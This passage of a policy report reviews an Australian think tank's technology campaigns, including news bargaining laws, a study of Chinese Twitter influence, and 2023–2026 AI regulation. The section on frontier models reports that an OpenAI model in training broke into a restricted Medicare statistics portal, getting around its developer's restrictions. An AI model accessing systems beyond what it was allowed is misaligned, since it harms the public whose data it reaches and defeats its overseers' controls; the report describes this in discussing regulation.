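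McIntyre also reported that some well-informed Australians saw the Code as a sideshow that risked legitimising the platforms' other behaviour. This objection was awkward for the Centre because the Code shared out money from targeted advertising without restricting the targeting, and a publisher that depends on such payments has less reason to want the business model to end.

A platform could avoid paying under the Code by not carrying news. This weakness became obvious in March 2024, when Meta, Facebook's parent company, said it would not renew its Australian news deals. Parliament addressed it on 20 August 2026 with the News Bargaining Incentive. *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* (Stan, 2026) reports that the law puts a 2.5 per cent levy on the Australian advertising revenue of search and social media platforms with more than A$250 million of such revenue,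 whether or not they carry news.

Platforms can reduce the levy to zero by making deals with at least eight news businesses. Each dollar paid to a large publisher takes A$1.50 off the levy, and each dollar paid to a small or medium one takes off A$2. No single deal can offset more than a quarter of the levy. A platform with A$1 billion in local advertising revenue would owe A$25 million, or nothing if it made deals worth about A$16.7 million with large publishers. The government hopes platforms will choose the deals because they are cheaper.

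The government lowered the maximum share for any one outlet from 25 to 17 per cent, then restored it after the large publishers Nine and News Corp objected, according to AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026). The final version also helped small publishers, with a larger loading for regional journalists and grants for outlets with revenue below A$150,000, according to AdNews' *News Bargaining Incentive passes parliament* (2026). The law does not cover AI platforms.

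The levy resembles the advertising tax that Lewis and Guiao suggested in 2021, but the money goes to news publishers rather than a public network. It also does not change how posts are ranked. The political risk comes largely from Washington. Gray (2026) reported in *The News Bargaining Incentive is put on ice* that the White House had called an earlier draft "foreign extortion".

In Canada, where a similar law had no levy behind it, Meta responded by removing news from Facebook and Instagram. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026), Meta said in November 2026 that the Canadian government was eager to make a deal to bring news back, and the minister responsible conspicuously declined to endorse the law.

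### Competition, influencers and disinformation

The Centre also pressed for more competition. It urged the government to adopt the ACCC's recommendations on Google's power in digital advertising, and in September 2022 it told the ACCC in "No choice, no rules" that social media users had too few alternatives. This is in some tension with its main argument, because if advertising rewards anger, platforms competing for the same advertisers might compete to provoke people. More choice would help most if some of the new services had a source of income other than advertising.

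The same submission asked for regulation of influencers, people who promote products to their online followers. Guiao had complained that influencers faced looser rules than traditional advertisers and profited while spreading misinformation and "shoddy advice".

In November 2020 the Centre asked DIGI, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, for a stronger code on disinformation. Having DIGI write the code was a problem, because companies rarely write strict rules for themselves. By 2023, according to DP-REG, the government planned to give the media regulator powers over disinformation. In November 2024 it abandoned the bill that would have granted them.

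Some of the best-known criticism of Google came from elsewhere in the Institute. "Google's Assessment of Google" (February 2021), which the Institute does not credit to the Centre, disputed the company's claim that it brought A$39 billion in benefits to Australian businesses and A$14 billion to consumers.

### *Tweet dreams*

The most detailed research the Centre published found less manipulation than headlines at the time suggested. *Tweet dreams* (Whelan-Shamy, Graham and colleagues, 2022) examined whether the Chinese government had run a campaign to influence Australian debate on Twitter. Three of the four authors worked at Queensland University of Technology and the fourth at the Institute.

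They chose two low points in Australia's relations with China in 2020, when a campaign seemed most likely. The first followed Australia's call for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. They collected 54,441 tweets from late June to mid-July that mentioned Australia together with either China or racism. The second came in November, when Zhao Lijian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, posted an image of an Australian soldier cutting an Afghan child's throat. They collected 14,927 replies to his post, about 80 per cent of the total.

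Automated accounts often reply in bulk, so the researchers examined the 100 accounts that replied most in the first set. Only five had sent more than 20 replies, and the busiest appeared to be a bot that posted about a different topic. The group sent 345 replies attacking the Chinese Communist Party, but only 228 about Australian racism, the theme the researchers expected from accounts linked to Beijing.

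They then looked for accounts that acted together, linking two accounts if both had retweeted the same post, shared the same link or replied to the same tweet within 60 seconds of each other at least twice. Once was enough for identical tweets. In the first set, seven of the ten largest groups of linked retweeters were hostile to Beijing, and another was made up of fans of the Korean pop band BTS.

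The replies to Zhao looked more suspicious. The largest cluster repeatedly pasted the same pro-China abuse, and of two of its main accounts, one had two followers and the other had none. But several other clusters attacked China, and only 30 pro-China accounts appeared in both sets, including Zhao's own. Some of the 30 seemed automated, and their activity peaked when Zhao tweeted. However, only a small share of their tweets concerned Australia, and more than half of their tweets got no retweets. Whelan-Shamy and colleagues concluded that such accounts were too few and too quiet to amount to a major state-backed campaign.

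The timing tests would miss a campaign whose operators waited two minutes between posts or reworded each message. They could also flag strangers who happened to reply to a busy thread within the same minute. The study could not detect activity on other platforms, and public tweets rarely show who is paying for them. When the researchers messaged one pro-China account, its owner said they did work for the Chinese government but tweeted only their own views.

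The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a defence and security think tank in Canberra, had been more alarmed. *Twitter data shows China using fake accounts to spread propaganda*, published on ASPI's commentary site, The Strategist, describes a study of almost 24,000 accounts that Twitter had removed and attributed to China. Whelan-Shamy and colleagues objected that such studies start with accounts already under suspicion. The objection is fair if the question is how much of a debate is fake, but for showing that China runs covert accounts at all, Twitter's removals are better evidence than a sample of ordinary tweets. The removed accounts mainly targeted Hong Kong and the Chinese diaspora, so both studies could be right.

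ASPI researchers later wrote in The Strategist that the Chinese Communist Party was probably behind a campaign that used the popular #auspol hashtag to target Australian domestic politics. This is a good reason not to apply the finding about two episodes in 2020 to later years, though it does not overturn that finding.

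## Rules for generative AI: the 2023 submission and what followed

In mid-2023, about eight months after ChatGPT's public release, the federal government invited comments on a discussion paper, "Safe and Responsible AI in Australia". Guiao responded for the Centre in July with a submission that the Australia Institute released as *No 'Responsible AI' without transparency and accountability*. He argued that companies and governments had produced plenty of ethical frameworks and pledges, and that these now needed to be backed by law.

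Guiao made five recommendations. He wanted companies to reveal what data they trained AI on, and Parliament to name AI in the Privacy Act. He also wanted payment for copyright holders, oversight of AI bodies funded by technology companies, and a register of AI risks followed by a moratorium on the most harmful uses. He did not repeat the Centre's 2020 demand for impact statements.

None of the five had fully become law by December 2026, although government policy had changed direction twice.

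### Australian policy from 2023 to 2026

At first the government moved towards binding rules. In September 2024 it published its *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*, which proposed a definition of high-risk AI and ten guardrails. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes the guardrails as preventive steps for organisations that develop or use such systems. That November a Senate committee called for a dedicated, economy-wide AI law that would treat general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, as high-risk, according to iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*. In their *Dissenting report*, Coalition senators McGrath and Reynolds answered that AI policy should protect security and intellectual property without limiting the opportunities AI offers.

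The government then dropped the guardrails. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws and voluntary guidance, supported by an AI Safety Institute announced on 25 November, according to MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan*. The institute's job, as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes it in *Keep Australians safe*, is to test AI systems and advise ministers and regulators. ADM+S, a university research centre on automated decisions, complained that the government had abandoned the guardrails "with almost no explanation" after two and a half years of work that had found existing laws inadequate.

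Prime Minister Anthony Albanese changed course again in a speech on 15 July 2026. He promised national AI standards, with legislation due in early 2027, and set up an Office of AI in his department to design them. The law firm Baker McKenzie called the speech a significant shift. A list of consumer safety priorities followed five days later, and Parliament appointed a joint committee on AI on 20 August.

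A security breach then pushed frontier models, the most capable AI systems, to the top of the agenda. In June, an OpenAI model still in training had broken into a restricted part of a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a generic email address that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026).

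On 10 November Albanese announced mandatory safeguards for frontier companies and a regulator to enforce them. The companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and report incidents quickly, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach, including one to consider criminal penalties for the worst violations. It has not yet introduced a bill to Parliament.

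### Training data and privacy

Guiao put disclosure of training data first, and his other demands partly depend on it. An author can't ask for payment, and a patient can't complain about the use of a health record, without knowing that a company used the material. The data that worried him included public posts, books used without their authors' consent, and financial or health information that people assume is private.

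His main example was weak. He wrote that Google had changed its terms so that it could train AI on any data its products captured, and he later used Gmail messages to illustrate the problem. But the news article he cited was about Google training on data scraped from the web. People may reasonably resent that too, though it is a different complaint from a company training on their private email.

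Developers can object that their choice of data is a trade secret, but a regulator could inspect the data in confidence. A more basic limitation is that a list of sources doesn't explain a model's behaviour. Guiao called the largest AI products "black boxes", but even an engineer who had read all the training data could not reliably predict what the model would do in a new situation. Disclosure would therefore help authors and privacy regulators more than it would help anyone trying to judge whether a model is safe.

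The 2024 Senate committee also wanted developers to be open about the copyrighted works they use. Australia still has no general duty of this kind. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* reports that the new standards would require frontier companies to keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks. These frameworks describe how a company manages risk, and would not show whether a particular book was in the training data.

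On privacy, it is unclear what naming AI in the Act would add, since the Act had applied to Bunnings' and Kmart's use of facial recognition without specifically mentioning the technology. The principles Guiao wanted to apply would matter more. They would require companies to collect only the data they needed, use it only for the purpose they collected it for, and get people's consent.

These principles fit badly with how developers build general-purpose models. Developers do not know all the uses of such a model in advance and usually benefit from more data, so "only what is needed" sets no obvious limit. Getting consent from everyone who has ever posted online is impossible in practice. Applied strictly, the principles might rule out training on scraped personal data altogether. Guiao did not discuss this consequence, though he expected the principles to expose how little AI companies had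 considered privacy.

Parliament amended the Privacy Act in 2024. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, some of the new rules take effect on 10 December 2026. Organisations will have to explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people. This is closer to the Centre's 2020 campaign than to its 2023 one, because it covers decisions rather than AI training. According to the Attorney-General's Department, a second round of reform, which the government says should also suit AI-driven services, is still under consultation.

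### Payment for creators

Guiao argued that AI companies were earning money from work they had taken without asking. He pointed to OpenAI's use of BookCorpus, a collection of unpublished book manuscripts, and to a lawsuit from authors. Some news publishers were starting to negotiate licences. He thought voluntary deals were too haphazard and wanted a mandate covering every owner of a large AI system. The Centre had made a similar complaint about Facebook's deals under the News Media Bargaining Code.

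The main practical difficulty is that developers do most of their training overseas, where Australian copyright law has little force. A duty to pay that applied only to training in Australia would give companies another reason to train elsewhere, which the government does not want. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* gives the office the task of helping to "unlock AI training in Australia", alongside strong copyright protection.

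These aims conflicted during 2026. In October 2025 the government had ruled out a text and data mining exception, which would let developers copy works for training without permission. It repeated this in its reply to the Senate committee, quoted in Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026). In July Albanese went further, calling the use of Australian work without the artist's control, including control of the price, "theft". But two months later, Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) reported that ministers were considering weaker protection and that Labor might allow training on local content.

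One option under discussion was a statutory licence, which permits use of a work for a fee, whether or not the author agrees. Another was extended collective licensing, which lets a collecting society license the work of people who never joined it, usually unless they opt out. Another reported option would protect developers from copyright claims if they paid into a fund or signed a set number of deals. Like the News Bargaining Incentive, this would reward companies for making deals, but a developer that needed only a set number could ignore other copyright holders.

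In an October letter to Albanese, News/Media Alliance (2026) and other groups representing rights holders strongly objected that such schemes would let developers take work first and would reduce what creators could charge for it. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026) predicted that creators would receive a tiny fraction of their work's value. Both groups speak for people with money at stake, but their objection points to a gap in Guiao's recommendation. He complained that authors had not consented, yet he asked only for compensation, which a compulsory licence could provide without their consent.

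The joint committee came closer to the creators' position. Its co-chair, Liberal senator Jonno Duniam, said in October that copyright holders needed both control and compensation (Xinhua, *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026). In its final report in November, the committee recommended a mechanism to make payment easier to enforce, with penalties for companies that do not comply (Dynamic Business, *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*). The government has not yet adopted the recommendation. *AI is learning from creators' work* (Bansal, 2026) reports that a large plaintiff law firm is exploring a class action.

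### Google and the National AI Centre

Guiao accepted that technology companies could outspend governments on AI and that their money might be welcome. He wanted independent oversight of the bodies that took it, since a company that sells AI has an interest in what those bodies recommend. His main example was the National AI Centre, then run by CSIRO, the national science agency. He described the centre as part of Google's Digital Future Initiative, an A$1 billion investment in Australia over five years.

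This was misleading. The federal government announced and funded the National AI Centre in its May 2021 budget, six months before Google announced its initiative. Google was a partner of the centre, so it was fair to ask about the company's influence, but the centre was a public programme. Guiao cited a notice from Austrade, the government's trade and investment agency, about Google's investment.

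He also cited Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher. He said Google fired her after her research highlighted inequality in large AI models, but Google maintains that she resigned. Gebru was a Google employee, so the dispute is better evidence about research inside a company than about outside bodies that take its money.

The general concern is still valid despite these poor examples. Universities could reply that publishing their funding and going through ordinary peer review is enough, and that special oversight of every corporate-sponsored project would be slow and expensive. They would probably be right about a small research grant, but a body that trains businesses and promotes standards across the country deserves closer attention.

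Australia has not created the system Guiao wanted, but it has built more expertise within government, notably in the AI Safety Institute. Under the frontier standards, outsiders would also evaluate companies' models. Who pays these evaluators will be important, because any who depend on a developer's fees would have the conflict of interest that worried Guiao.

### The moratorium and extreme risk

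Guiao suggested that his risk register include three uses of AI that could be highly dangerous: widespread political manipulation with deepfakes, social scoring systems that discriminate against particular groups, and the automation of weapons and military systems. He wanted a moratorium on the uses the government identified as most harmful.

A moratorium would not work equally well for all three. A government can simply decline to run a social scoring system. Deepfakes are made with image, video and audio tools that also have harmless uses, so a moratorium would have to ban either the tools or the deception. On weapons, Australia could restrain its own forces but not an adversary's, which is the usual argument against acting alone. Guiao also set no condition for ending the moratorium, whereas the Human Rights Commission had set one for facial recognition.

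Australia has neither the register nor the moratorium. The abandoned guardrails were the closest equivalent, since they would have imposed duties on high-risk uses. The government is encouraging military use of AI rather than restricting it. It will treat AI as a "critical and urgent innovation priority" for defence and national security, according to Baker McKenzie's summary of the July speech.

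Guiao called predictions that AI would end life on Earth, or end scarcity, "little more than hype", and thought such conflicting stories had made it harder for governments to produce useful policy. He gave no argument against either prediction, and the conflict between them is not evidence that both are wrong. A better defence of his priorities is that a government with few AI experts should start with the harms it can already see. He also warned against being naive about what the technology could do, but all three of his examples were harms that people would cause by using AI in a particular way.

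Gradient Institute, a non-profit AI research body, told the same consultation that some dangers came from the models themselves. It said the government's paper neither acknowledged nor addressed the new risks to public safety from frontier models. It also thought the government's "risk-based" approach would target controls poorly, because an application's risks depend on its context. The same chatbot might need different rules in a hospital and in a travel agency. Gradient therefore wanted existing regulators to handle particular applications, since a health regulator, for example, already understands hospitals. A new expert body would assist them and could write and enforce rules for frontier models.

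The Medicare breach fits Gradient's analysis much better than Guiao's. OpenAI was still training the model, so a register of harmful applications would not have covered it. Albanese announced rules on security, evaluation and incident reporting, which can apply during training. OpenAI's slow reporting of the breach does support Guiao's distrust of voluntary pledges, and the breach is hardly evidence that AI will end life on Earth. But his moratorium did not account for a model that got around its developer's restrictions.

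By 2026 the government was taking frontier models seriously. The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory*, which tells federal agencies how to prepare, calls them an anticipated "step change in capability". It warns of a "vulnerability storm" as AI makes old systems and known flaws more dangerous. In *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*, the technology reporter cmwlsn (2026) was pleasantly surprised in September that the consultation on the national standards covered frontier safety, because experts had been asking for this but it had hardly come up.

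In October the joint committee went further than the standards, recommending that independent experts be placed inside leading AI companies, and that security agencies get early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the committee that the company would support mandatory incident reporting. That was a fairly easy concession for a company that had just apologised for a breach, and it leaves open how much access OpenAI would give outsiders.

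### Later work at Per Capita and the Institute

Most of these events came after the Centre had closed, and other organisations made the later arguments. The most ambitious idea from Per Capita, where Lewis and Guiao had moved, was "A Public Australian AI" (May 2024). Per Capita's *Responsible Technology* page describes it as a call for not-for-profit AI infrastructure made in Australia for the public good.

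The proposal applies the thinking behind the Centre's plan for a social network at the ABC to AI, and cost is again the obvious problem. Guiao himself wrote in 2023 that governments might be unable to match the technology companies' spending. The joint committee has since made the more modest suggestion of reserving some computing capacity for domestic use, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. That would help Australian researchers and businesses that can't get enough computing power, but it would not by itself produce a publicly owned model.

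Per Capita also made a submission on the mandatory guardrails in October 2024, arguing that AI should benefit most Australians, not only the companies that make it. In August 2025 it published "Checking for MistAIkes", a report that used real-world studies to challenge popular claims about AI and productivity. Those studies are now a poor guide to how much AI can do, because the systems of late 2026 are far more capable. The report's discussion of the costs that productivity figures leave out has dated less. Lewis wrote about whether to slow AI in a 2026 column for *Guardian Australia*.

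The Institute continued separately, with work on AI in workplaces in 2024, copyright in 2025 and data centres in 2026. Its news and opinion site, The Point, has been sceptical of the AI industry and of Parliament's handling of it. In The Point's *AI Select Committee*, published in October 2026, Darcie Newland asked whether the joint committee was an exercise in scrutiny or "a corporate sales pitch". The committee's final report gives some support to both views, since it recommends penalties over copyright but also backs the data centres that AI companies want to build.

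The following month, the musician Paul Dempsey warned in The Point's *'A tax haven for cultural content'* that Australia could become a "laundering haven" for AI. He presumably feared that if Australia weakened its copyright law, companies would come to train on work they would have to license elsewhere.
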